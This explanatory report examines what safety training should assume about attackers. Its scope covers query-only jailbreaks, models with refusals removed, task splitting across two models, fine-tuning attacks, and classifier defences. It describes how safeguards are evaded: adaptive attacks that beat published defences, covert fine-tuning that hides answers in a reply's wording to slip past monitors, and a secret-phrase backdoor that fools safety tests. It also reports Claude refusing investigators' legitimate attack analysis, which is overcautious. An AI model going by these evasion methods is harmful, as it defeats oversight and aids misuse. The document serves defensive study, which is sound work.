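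An attacker can also divide one job between models. The operators in Deepwatch's account used DeepSeek for the reasoning that Claude would have restricted, and Claude Code to act on the results. So when one model refuses, the attacker may lose only the difference in capability between that model and the best one that will comply. This difference was large for the influenza researcher, but it may be small for a hacker who needs competent code and can get it from DeepSeek.

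### Models with the refusals already removed

People can download a model that someone else has already altered to make it more permissive. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Some uploaders market their models for hacking. In early October, about six weeks after the weights of GLM-5.3 became public, Hugging Face took down an altered version whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work. Another altered version by the same uploader stayed up, and its maker claims that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

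The number of altered models doesn't measure how much harm people do with them. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops Heretic, a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that it simply turns a model into "an answering machine". People can have honest reasons to want one. After the break-in of July 2026, Hugging Face's investigators needed a model that would analyse an attack, and Claude refused to help them.

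Downloads are a better guide to demand, though a rough one. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five supposedly uncensored models that their uploaders had rigged to infect the computers of people who ran them. The uploads were obscure, but by 27 November they had 2,428 downloads in total, including 1,488 for a single altered copy of the Chinese model Qwen3.5. Some of these may be repeat or automated downloads, and the figures don't show what anyone wanted the models for.

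Removing a model's refusals takes some skill and money, but only one person has to do it. If altering that copy of Qwen3.5 had cost $200, the most that Lermen and colleagues needed for Llama 2, that would be about 13 cents per download. If a developer made removal 100 times as expensive, the person doing it would need $20,000, but that would still be only about $13 per download if the number of downloads stayed the same.

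Making a model more expensive to alter therefore protects it mainly by discouraging the few people who might alter it and share the result. A hobbyist who gives models away might well refuse to spend $20,000, but a business could expect to earn it back. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) reports that a company called Abliteration.ai started selling access to open-weight models without safeguards in September 2026. At $20 each, 1,000 monthly payments would cover the $20,000, excluding the cost of running the service.

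Customers of a hosted service like this don't need powerful hardware either. They send requests and read answers, as they would with any API-served model, except that someone with access to the weights has already removed the refusals. It would be a mistake for the developer of an open-weight model to prepare only for attackers like these customers, who can only type prompts. The developer needs to consider what the most capable person willing to share an altered copy can do, since everyone else can use that person's work.

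Jailbreaks spread in a similar way. The agent framework in Unit 42's case came with a jailbreaking add-on, so its users didn't have to invent their own jailbreaks. But a provider can try to patch its hosted model against a popular jailbreak, while an altered copy of an open-weight model keeps working.

Platforms can still limit how far such copies spread. In Stokel-Walker's article, Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguished this from offering the modified models to everyone.

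### Attackers who do compute gradients

The clearest case of real attackers computing gradients is the creation of nonconsensual sexual images of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes image models that users built to reproduce particular people's likenesses. Civitai, another model-sharing site, hosted these models until pressure from payment companies led it to ban them. Users then reuploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

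An ordinary image model can't produce a good likeness of someone who hardly appears in its training data. Someone who wants one collects photographs of that person and fine-tunes an open model on them. The training program computes the gradients at every step, so the user can do this without knowing what a gradient is.

Unlike the norm-bounded attacker, these people are adding an ability that the original model lacked. If the original model had been trained not to make such pictures, the same fine-tuning could remove that restriction too. One person's work again serves many others, because anyone who downloads the finished model can make new pictures by typing a description. After the ban on Civitai, the models moved to other sites. In June 2026 Transformer, the publication that carried Stokel-Walker's article, reported that Hugging Face was hosting tools for making fake nude pictures of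 senior US political figures.

In a second example from Anthropic's weapons cases, a group in Russia, probably freelancers, was using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones. The group trained its own image classifier on combat footage from Ukraine to tell enemy targets from friendly ones. Anthropic could ban the group's accounts but could not take back the classifier.

Nobody in the cases above used a provider's fine-tuning service to remove refusals, although Zhan and colleagues had shown that it was possible. Criminals may prefer open models, where no provider reads their training data. Some may also have used a fine-tuning service this way without any provider noticing or reporting it.

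### What the record misses

Most of what the public knows about misuse of hosted models comes from the companies that host them. These companies can report only what they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of them used AI to write malware. But Anthropic selected these accounts because it knew enough about them to classify their techniques, so the share could be quite different among the other accounts it banned. Nobody can calculate the share for the accounts it missed. Anthropic also warns that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse", since it picked the most notable and novel ones.

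When misuse happens outside the providers' servers, investigators depend heavily on attackers' mistakes. Unit 42 found the attacker in Zhuhai because the agent had responded to a command by exposing the attacker's home directory on the open internet. Malbear found the telecom attacker's files during a routine search for exposed directories. An attacker who runs a model privately and makes no such mistake leaves little for anyone to find. The victims may discover the break-in, but they often can't tell whether a model helped, or which one.

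Providers sometimes see some of the use of privately run models. A defence researcher in China was using Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences, and connected that software to another model running on an internal network. Anthropic saw this only because the researcher was also using Claude.

Suppose people misuse hosted models 100 times and private copies 100 times, and providers detect half of the hosted cases while outsiders discover only 1% of the private ones. The public record will then contain 50 cases of hosted misuse and one of private misuse, although the two are equally common. The real detection rates are unknown, so the large share of query access among documented attacks is weak evidence about its share of all attacks. The documented cases do show that attackers split up tasks, buy stolen access and switch models when one refuses.

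Evidence about misuse also goes out of date quickly. On 3 November 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that AI was helping to uncover far more software flaws, but that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in their exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC issued its statement about a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. On 1 December, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency told organisations to reassess their risk because two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built.

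The attackers in Anthropic's cyber cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable Fable and Mythos models, and notes that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to do harmful hacking. So these cases give little evidence of what attackers would do with a model that capable if they could download it and remove its refusals.

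## What should safety training assume when attackers can only send queries?

Most of the documented attackers had only an account, often someone else's. Such an attacker can write anything, study the model's replies and try a new approach after every refusal. Security researchers call an attack adaptive when it is tailored to the particular defence it faces. But the provider sees every request, and can slow the attacker down or close the account.

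Since June 2026, Anthropic has had Claude add a short safety assessment after each of its responses, including a score for how urgently a person should review the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5's assessments flag 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labels potentially harmful and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. If a provider banned users at the first flag, and the errors fell at random, an honest user would have a 63% chance of being banned within 100 conversations. The provider therefore has to review flags or wait for several of them, and the attacker can keep trying in the meantime.

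### Borrowing gradients from an open model

The researchers who fooled Gmail's malware scanner could work on a copy of the model it used. An API user usually has to compute gradients on a different, open-weight model, send the resulting text to the hosted model and hope the attack transfers.

Zou and colleagues, whose method the Gmail researchers had adapted, made this approach well known with *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). Strings of text developed only on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, nearly always worked on larger Vicuna models, and some worked on models with quite different designs. Within months, *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (2023) reported much weaker transfer. A string took about 12 hours to find on two data-centre GPUs and succeeded far less often on models other than the Vicuna model it was developed on.

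The evidence on later models is mixed. *SlotGCG* (2026) reports that strings developed on Vicuna-7B transferred to hosted models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at least as well as the 2023 strings had transferred to the models of that time. In *Snare* (2026), however, strings that worked on an open model failed entirely on lightly fine-tuned versions of the same model.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) compares a gradient-based attack with one that needs only queries. In the query-only attack, a language model writes attacks and revises them according to the target's replies. The experiments tested agent hijacking, so the results may not carry over to jailbreaks. On the small open model Qwen3-4B, the gradient-based attack succeeded 24.1% of the time and the query-only attack 45.2%. Attacks developed with gradients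 on open models did not transfer to GPT-5, where the query-only attack succeeded about 5% of the time.

Hofer and colleagues attribute the poor performance of gradient-based attacks to unstable optimisation at reasonable computing budgets, so an attacker with more computing power might do better. But for now, a developer training a hosted model should worry more about an attacker who writes persuasive text and learns from the replies than about one who computes gradients on another model.

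### Attacks tailored to the defence

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, some against jailbreaks and others against agent hijacking. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. They had typically tested their defences against a fixed list of known attacks, or against a general-purpose attack not adapted to the defence.

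The researchers used four methods and chose whichever seemed most likely to work against each defence. Some attacks used gradients. Others used reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes attacks and is trained to produce more of the kinds that succeed. The third method was a search in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the best attacks found so far. In the fourth, more than 500 people competed to break defences by hand.

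| Kind of defence | Defences | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training the model on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the rest |
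| A hidden check | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; 95% for MELON |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, with rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and a reported 2% against MetaSecAlign. Knowledge of the defence helped, but wasn't always necessary. The search method beat MELON 76% of the time without any information about its hidden check, and 95% of the time once the attacker knew how the check worked. On a selection of cases, the search succeeded 69% of the time and the human contestants, taken together, 100%. Because this compares one program with hundreds of people, it doesn't show that a typical person would beat the program.

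Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much work it would take. They set no tight limit on computing, and when attacking filters, their search had access to the filter's confidence score, which a provider would normally keep private. Their results are good evidence that a determined attacker would eventually get past these defences, but they don't show how many accounts the attacker would lose before succeeding.

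The three defences that changed the model's weights matter most for safety training. Their developers had trained them on attacks prepared in advance, and new attacks got through. In work on images, the training that held up was the method Mądry and colleagues used, which generates new attacks at every training step. Developers of language models can apply the same principle, but they have no text attack as fast and reliable as the ones for images.

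### Constitutional Classifiers

Three of the four filters in that study were small, general-purpose models. Anthropic has put much more effort into filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a narrow subject. It calls them Constitutional Classifiers because their training starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what is and isn't allowed. Explaining high-school chemistry is allowed, for example, but helping someone acquire restricted chemicals isn't. A language model turns the list into training examples, which Anthropic varies with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreaks. In the first version, one classifier checked the request, and another checked the answer as the model wrote it and could cut it off partway.

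In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours and submitting 113 reports. None described a technique that got answers to all ten test questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give.

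This prototype also refused 44% of ordinary traffic, so it was unusable as a product. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate and raised the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In automated tests about chemical weapons, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. Human attackers did better than the automated tests. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports that four participants in a seven-day contest got answers to all eight test questions, and one of them found a fully universal jailbreak.

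*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that needs less computation. A simple probe reads the guarded model's internal activations during every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which judges the question and answer together. The system refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to computation. The probe is still an external safeguard, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged and anyone running a stolen copy could leave it out.

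Human testers made about 198,000 attempts on the new system over roughly 1,736 hours and found one high-risk flaw, a technique that got the system to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the usual detail. Testers had found 13 such flaws in 695,000 attempts on the older design. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up 3.7 flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The new system is probably stronger, but one flaw is too little evidence to be sure. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the contest found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and considerable effort.

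In February 2026, Davies and colleagues, most of them at AISI, reported that an automated attack using only queries had beaten both Anthropic's classifiers and OpenAI's input filter for GPT-5. The attack took months to develop. It used 660,000 queries and cost $330 against Anthropic's system, and used 800,000 queries and cost $210 against OpenAI's. Many of the queries set off the filters, but the companies had exempted the researchers' accounts from bans. If one query in a thousand had led to a ban, an ordinary attacker would have lost about 660 accounts while beating Anthropic's system.

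A developer can't count on a jailbreak elaborate enough to get past the filters to also make the model's answers poor. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. Newer models lose less performance. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks and found that the small Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on average, but Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7%. The loss may be greater on long tasks, since a version of Opus 4.6 working as an agent lost 40% in a preliminary experiment.

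### How much of the protection comes from training?

Sharma and colleagues tested a sample of the prompts from their contest against different protections. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on a model without safety training and 14% on one with it. Adding a classifier for requests lowered the rate to 2%, and then adding one for answers lowered it to 0.5%. Safety training therefore contributed 2 percentage points of the total 15.5-point reduction, and the classifiers contributed 13.5.

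This comparison is somewhat unfair to safety training. The contestants were attacking a model that already had it, so they had chosen wording it wouldn't refuse. Some had changed their questions so much that the answers were no longer harmful, which helps explain why even the model without safety training scored only 16%. But the chemical-weapons tests, which used jailbreaks assembled in a different way, had a similar result. All of those jailbreaks had worked on a model without safety training. Safety training stopped 14% of them, and adding the classifiers raised that to more than 95%.

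Both tests used jailbreaks. Safety training works much better against direct harmful requests, as CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 showed. If a provider dropped safety training, its filters would have to handle those requests as well as the jailbreaks.

Protection also varies by subject. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the speaker said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, though AISI has found weaknesses in every system it has tested. The speaker credited such gains to developers' investment in separate classifiers or extra training, not to the models becoming more capable, so it is hard to tell whether the classifiers or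 the training produced them. The ten-minute result does show that an expert can get past ordinary refusals in minutes.

Anthropic relied heavily on external safeguards for Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Classifiers look for risky requests and pass them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happens in under 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected defenders, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards lifted.

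Soon after the release, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak for Fable 5. The US Commerce Department then imposed export controls that led to a temporary worldwide shutdown, CybersecAsia reports. Anthropic brought the model back with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). The classifiers deliberately block some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and Anthropic can widen or narrow this safety margin later.

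### Counting attempts and bans

Blocking 99% of attempts may sound close to complete protection, but it depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure leads to a ban with probability q. The attacker gets another attempt only after failing without a ban, which happens with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). Adding up the chances of succeeding on the first attempt, the second and so on gives the probability that an account succeeds before its ban:

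$$P = p + p(1-p)(1-q) + p(1-p)^2(1-q)^2 + \dots = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)(1-q)}$$

With p = 0.01 and q = 0.05 on a hosted model, P is 0.01 / 0.0595, or about 17%. An attacker with ten such accounts has about an 84% chance (1 − 0.83¹⁰) of succeeding with at least one. On a downloaded copy, q is zero and P is 1, so an attacker facing the same 99% refusal rate will eventually succeed. This takes 100 attempts on average, which a computer can make unattended.

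| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of a ban per failure | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 50% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | None (downloaded copy) | Certain in the long run | Not needed |

Making refusals ten times as reliable helps the provider about as much as making bans ten times as likely. When the chance of success per attempt (p) and the chance of a ban per attempt (q) are both small, the attacker's chance of succeeding before a ban (P) is close to p / (p + q), so it depends mainly on the ratio of p to q. On a downloaded copy, where there are no bans, the same improvement in refusals only raises the average number of attempts needed for a success from 100 to 1,000.

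The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that p and q stay constant. Real attackers learn from their failures, which raises p. Some requests may fail no matter how often the attacker repeats them, even with unlimited attempts on a private copy. A provider that links several accounts to one person can ban them together, so ten accounts may help the attacker much less than ten separate chances would. Stolen accounts help the attacker because the provider has to be more careful about closing them.

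It also counts a single harmful answer as success. If a project needs three answers, each as hard to get as the first, the chance of getting them all from one account falls to 17% of 17% of 17%, or about 0.5%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the attacker can reuse it for the other answers. Providers therefore have good reason to concentrate on universal jailbreaks, even if some single answers get out.

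Safety training for a hosted model should assume an attacker who adapts, and be tested against one. It doesn't have to stop every attempt if the provider can see the attempts and its bans make further attempts harder. It also doesn't have to withstand changes to the weights, unless the provider sells fine-tuning or someone steals the model.

### Splitting a task, and using two models

Bans depend on the provider noticing something wrong, and splitting up the work, as the Iranian spyware developer did, makes that harder. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) measures how well splitting works for an attacker with two models. The attacker runs a weak open model that refuses nothing, and has query access to a strong hosted model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model breaks a harmful question into harmless-looking ones, the strong model answers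 those, and the weak model combines the answers.

Testing this required questions that the weak models got wrong, that well-guarded models refused, and that strong models could answer when they didn't refuse. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions qualified. When asked directly, GPT-5 gave the right answer to 1.3% of them. The best of four conventional jailbreaks raised this to 18.7%, and splitting the questions into smaller ones raised it to 50.6%. GPT-5 answered rather than refused 48.3% of the smaller questions. Splitting didn't beat jailbreaks on every model, and its advantage was greatest on GPT-5, the model that refused most.

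The rise from 1.3% overstates how much the attacker learned. The questions were multiple-choice, so someone guessing would get some right, while a refusal scores nothing. The researchers also treated the answer that several strong models agreed on as the correct one. Answering exam questions about biology is also much easier than making a weapon. The experiment does show that a model can refuse nearly every harmful question and still supply much of the knowledge needed to answer them.

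As with the spyware, more safety training wouldn't solve this without turning away honest users. Filters that judge one prompt at a time also struggle. Brown and colleagues measured how often the filter Llama Guard rated a harmful prompt as more suspicious than a harmless one. Random guessing would score 50%. Llama Guard scored 71% on jailbreaks and 60% on split questions. After training on examples of the attacks, it scored 89% and 76%.

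A monitor that keeps up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts and judges them together was more successful. With a larger model as the judge, the score on split questions rose from 71% for single prompts to 86% for whole users. Attackers could still hide by mixing in harmless requests, and catching them then meant flagging many more innocent users. The method also relies on each person keeping one account. A reseller who mixes a dozen customers in one account, and opens another after a ban, spoils the history that the monitor needs.

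The provider of the strong model never sees the weak one, which runs on the attacker's computer. Brown and colleagues define the strong model's contribution as the attacker's score with its help minus the weak model's score alone. Their main weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, is small and was old by late 2026. A better open model would answer more of the questions by itself, so the strong model would have less to add, but it might also be better at splitting up the questions it still couldn't answer.

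## What changes when a provider lets customers fine-tune?

An attacker with fine-tuning access can train a hosted model to stop refusing, instead of searching for prompts that get past its refusals. The customer uploads a file of example conversations, each pairing a request with the desired answer, and the provider trains a copy of its model on them and hosts it for that customer.

Businesses use fine-tuning to teach a model a house style or a specialised task. The provider can screen the customer's data, add its own examples, choose the training settings, and test the fine-tuned copy before the customer can use it. Afterwards, it can filter requests and answers, delete the copy, or close the account.

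Bans are less effective against attackers who can fine-tune a model than against those who can only send queries, because a fine-tuned copy that no longer refuses may give a harmful answer on the first attempt. The provider has to catch the attacker by checking the training data when it arrives, testing the fine-tuned copy, or reading its answers.

### Ten examples for 20 cents

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. They tested the model on 330 new requests covering 11 kinds of prohibited use, and GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 1.8% before fine-tuning to 88.8% after. On a small Llama 2 chat model, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50%, and fifty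 raised it to 80.3%.

OpenAI was already screening customers' data, but it accepted even a set of 100 openly harmful examples. GPT-4 flagged all 100 when the researchers asked it to judge them, so better screening was possible. It flagged none of ten other examples, which contained nothing harmful but made the model more obedient, and fine-tuning on those ten raised the share of harmful responses from zero to 87.3%.

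These results are now history. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo were due to shut down on 23 October 2026.

### Losing refusals by accident

Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers, and the harmful share rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly, another harmless collection, raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. Llama 2 showed smaller increases. Fine-tuning may have undone some of the safety training, or training the model to be more helpful may have made it less likely to refuse. Faster, rougher training settings generally did more damage to Llama 2, so a provider can reduce the damage by controlling these settings.

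Li and colleagues' own tests confirmed that harmless examples can weaken refusals, but the size of the effect varies. Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, studied models that take a few training steps on each question before answering it and then discard the changes. When the models trained only on the text of a harmful request, without an answer, the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer in ten tries rose from 4% to 17% on average, but it hardly changed for the two largest models.

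A school that fine-tunes a tutoring chatbot could therefore end up with one that is more willing to help a pupil write malware, even though nobody has attacked the model and the pupil can only query it. Testing the fine-tuned model suits this case well, because an honest customer isn't trying to hide anything.

The provider can also mix examples of refusals into the fine-tuning data. Adding 500 of them to Alpaca lowered the share of harmful responses from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the original 5.5%, and adding 1,000 worked no better.

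### Later attacks on hosted models

Providers had improved their screening by the time Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) published *Jailbreak-Tuning*. The researchers attacked GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, several Gemini models and Claude 3 Haiku through commercial fine-tuning services. Their main experiments used 100 harmful examples, about 2% of the fine-tuning data. A job cost $50 on average and took between an hour and a half and four hours. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service, which hosted Claude 3 Haiku, screened the data, but Google's Vertex AI did not.

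The most effective version trains the model to be especially susceptible to a particular jailbreak. It scored close to the maximum on every model, on a scale that measures both how harmful and how useful the answers are. Of the four OpenAI models given a general-knowledge test, three scored about as well as before and GPT-4.1 mini scored worse.

Screening helped by forcing the attackers to dilute their harmful data. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, they could also upload only harmful examples, and doing so produced a harmfulness score about 50 percentage points higher than the 2% mixture did. On Gemini 2.0 Flash, the difference was only 10 to 20 points because the diluted data already worked well. How strict the screening needs to be therefore depends on how easily the model learns from a few harmful examples.

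Murphy and colleagues conclude that anyone releasing a fine-tunable model should assume they are also releasing its "evil twin", equally capable and free of safeguards. That seems right for open weights but somewhat too strong for a hosted model, because the provider can still read the fine-tuned model's outputs and delete them. Whatever filters the providers had in 2025 did not prevent these attacks. But the experiments did not test a fine-tuned model behind filters like Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which were published after Claude 3 Haiku's release in March 2024.

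Antonelli and colleagues tried their attacks on Tinker, a commercial service for fine-tuning open-weight models. After ten training steps, gpt-oss-120b gave a harmful answer to every test request within ten tries, at a cost of less than $2. The version of the attack that trained only on the request never succeeded on Tinker. Anyone can download gpt-oss-120b, so an attacker could do the same thing privately, and the service mainly saves them from having to provide the hardware. We can learn little about closed models from this result.

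### Why checking one example at a time is not enough

Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that no improvement in screening will be enough if the provider still judges each training example, and each later exchange with the model, separately.

The argument starts from the fact that providers allow harmless requests that contain harmful text. For example, OpenAI's published rules permit a forum's moderators to use a model to classify a post about bombs. It also depends on the assumption that a model can word a harmless reply in several ordinary ways, and that the same choices of wording are available across many questions.

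If both are true, an attacker can use fine-tuning to give each wording a hidden meaning. The attacker then includes a harmful question in a permitted request, and the model's choice of wording encodes the answer. Every exchange, during training and afterwards, is one that an honest user could have had with the original model, so a screen that checks only that exchange cannot block it without blocking honest users too.

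Davies and colleagues tested this through OpenAI's service with multiple-choice questions about homemade explosives. After training on 1,035 examples, GPT-4o answered 98.4% of new questions correctly with each of two versions of the attack. When the researchers added their own monitors, one to look for broken rules and one to look for anything suspicious, the scores fell only to 96.7% and 82%. Scores for two older attacks, which relied on ciphers or hidden codes, fell to 16.4% and 34.4% because their exchanges looked strange.

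Banning harmful text from training data would not be enough. When the researchers trained on harmless general-knowledge questions instead, the two versions without monitors still answered 96.7% and 98.4% of the explosives questions, and 69.2% and 79.5% of the questions about copyright theft. The provider would have to ban harmful text from later requests as well, and would lose the forum moderators as customers. It could instead force every reply into standard wording, but customers often want to control the wording.

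The argument about separate checks is convincing, but the attack passes very little information at a time. A choice among four answers carries two bits. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that a model could spell out longer answers one letter at a time. A page of 2,000 characters would then take 2,000 requests. They don't consider this the most practical attack.

### Looking at datasets, accounts and whole models

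A provider that looks at a whole dataset can see patterns that no single example shows. In the main experiment, each version of the attack used only four different replies across all 1,035 examples, and a careful reviewer might notice the repetition. Davies and colleagues anticipated this and tried 36 wordings, nine for each answer. GPT-4o mini learned them with little loss of accuracy.

That dataset had 670 examples, so each wording appeared about 18 times, always with the same correct answer. If wording and answer were unrelated, the chance of all 18 answers matching would be (1/4)¹⁷, or less than one in ten billion. A monitor that compared wordings with answers would easily find the pattern. But its designer may not know what to compare, since an attacker could use the length or style of the reply instead, or bury the examples in unrelated data. Davies and colleagues did not test such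 a monitor, so it is unclear whether one would catch these attacks.

Accounts can also be hard to judge. Someone who sends 2,000 requests containing text about explosives should stand out, but so would a company that moderates forums, so the provider may have to find out who the customer is. Resellers make that harder, though Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* describe a partial remedy from November 2026. Resellers can now attach an anonymous label for each user to their requests, so that Google can act against one user without suspending a whole project. This works only if the reseller labels users honestly.

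The provider can also test the fine-tuned copy by asking it harmful questions. Qi and colleagues showed how an attacker could get a model past such a test. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse ordinary harmful requests but comply when a request included a secret phrase. Its answers got the worst score 4.2% of the time without the phrase and 63.3% of the time with it.

Antonelli and colleagues propose a test that doesn't rely on the copy's answers. The provider keeps a private list of 100 harmful questions, each with the opening of a harmful answer. It measures the perplexity of each opening, meaning how unexpected the model finds the text, before and after fine-tuning. If the perplexity of opening *i* falls by *Dᵢ*, the test score is

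$$d = \frac{\bar{D}}{s_D}$$

where D̄ is the average fall and s_D is the standard deviation of the falls. An average fall of 3 with a standard deviation of 4 gives a score of 0.75. That would raise an alarm for Llama 3 8B, which has a threshold of 0.56, but not for Qwen3 8B, with a threshold of 0.77.

On four small models, the test caught every attack and flagged at most 2% of harmless fine-tuning jobs. The provider can also run it without reading the customer's data. But these attackers weren't trying to evade the test, and the researchers expect that an attacker probably could by guessing its questions or training the model to keep scores of this kind low. The hidden-wording attack might also evade it, because the model never has to write a harmful sentence.

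### Which defences carry over to released weights

A provider can combine these defences so that an attacker has to get past all of them. This matters because Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stop attacks from another.

| Defence | Result in the experiments | What happens once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the data | GPT-4 flagged all 100 openly harmful examples, but none of ten subtler ones | The attacker trains on anything |
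| Adding refusals during training | 100 refusals mixed with 100 harmful examples cut the harmful share from 91.8% to 23% | The attacker leaves them out |
| Testing the finished copy | Caught every simple attack on four small models, but a secret phrase can fool a test based on harmful questions | The attacker skips the test |
| Monitoring the copy's use | Blocked most answers from older covert attacks, but few from the hidden-wording attack | The attacker runs the copy without a monitor |
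| Building in resistance before release | Murphy and colleagues knew of no method that had proved robust by 2025 | The resistance stays until someone removes it |

Adding refusal examples during fine-tuning changes only the customer's copy of the weights. Someone who downloads the original model starts from the original weights and chooses their own training data. Qi and colleagues suggest that open-source training software could add refusal examples by default. This would help honest users avoid losing refusals by accident, but an attacker could switch it off. The only resistance an attacker can't avoid starting with is what the developer built in beforehand through tamper-resistant training.

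### Who still offers fine-tuning

A provider can avoid most of these problems by not selling fine-tuning, and by late 2026 the leading companies offered little of it for their strongest models. OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to new organisations on 7 May 2026. In July it shut out organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, along with their fine-tuned versions, on 14 January.

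As quoted in the forum post *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, OpenAI's notice gives no safety reason. The customer who posted it suspects that the company wants to save money. The decision will still stop attackers who depend on the public service from fine-tuning OpenAI's models.

Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) announced fine-tuning for what was then its fastest and cheapest model. In June 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* listed models from Amazon and Meta, but Claude 3 Haiku was still the only one from Anthropic. An attacker who used fine-tuning to remove Claude 3 Haiku's refusals would get a model more than two years old.

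Google accepts more risk. It made fine-tuning generally available for Gemini 3.5 Flash in October 2026 and for Gemini 3.8 Flash on 20 November, less than three months after that model's general release. It is also previewing a form of reinforcement learning in which customers write the rules for rewarding the model's answers. Screening example answers can't be enough there, because those rules also shape what the model learns. Google has announced no fine-tuning for the stronger Gemini 4 models in its release notes up to 23 November.

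Each of these policies is a choice of threat model. A company that withholds fine-tuning for its strongest model faces only attackers who send prompts, unless the model is stolen. If it sells fine-tuning for a weaker model, it limits what an attacker can gain to what that model can do. Honest customers lose a way to adapt the best models to their work. Some may turn to open-weight models, which they can fine-tune without a provider checking the data or the result.

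## Can trained refusals survive an attacker who holds the weights?

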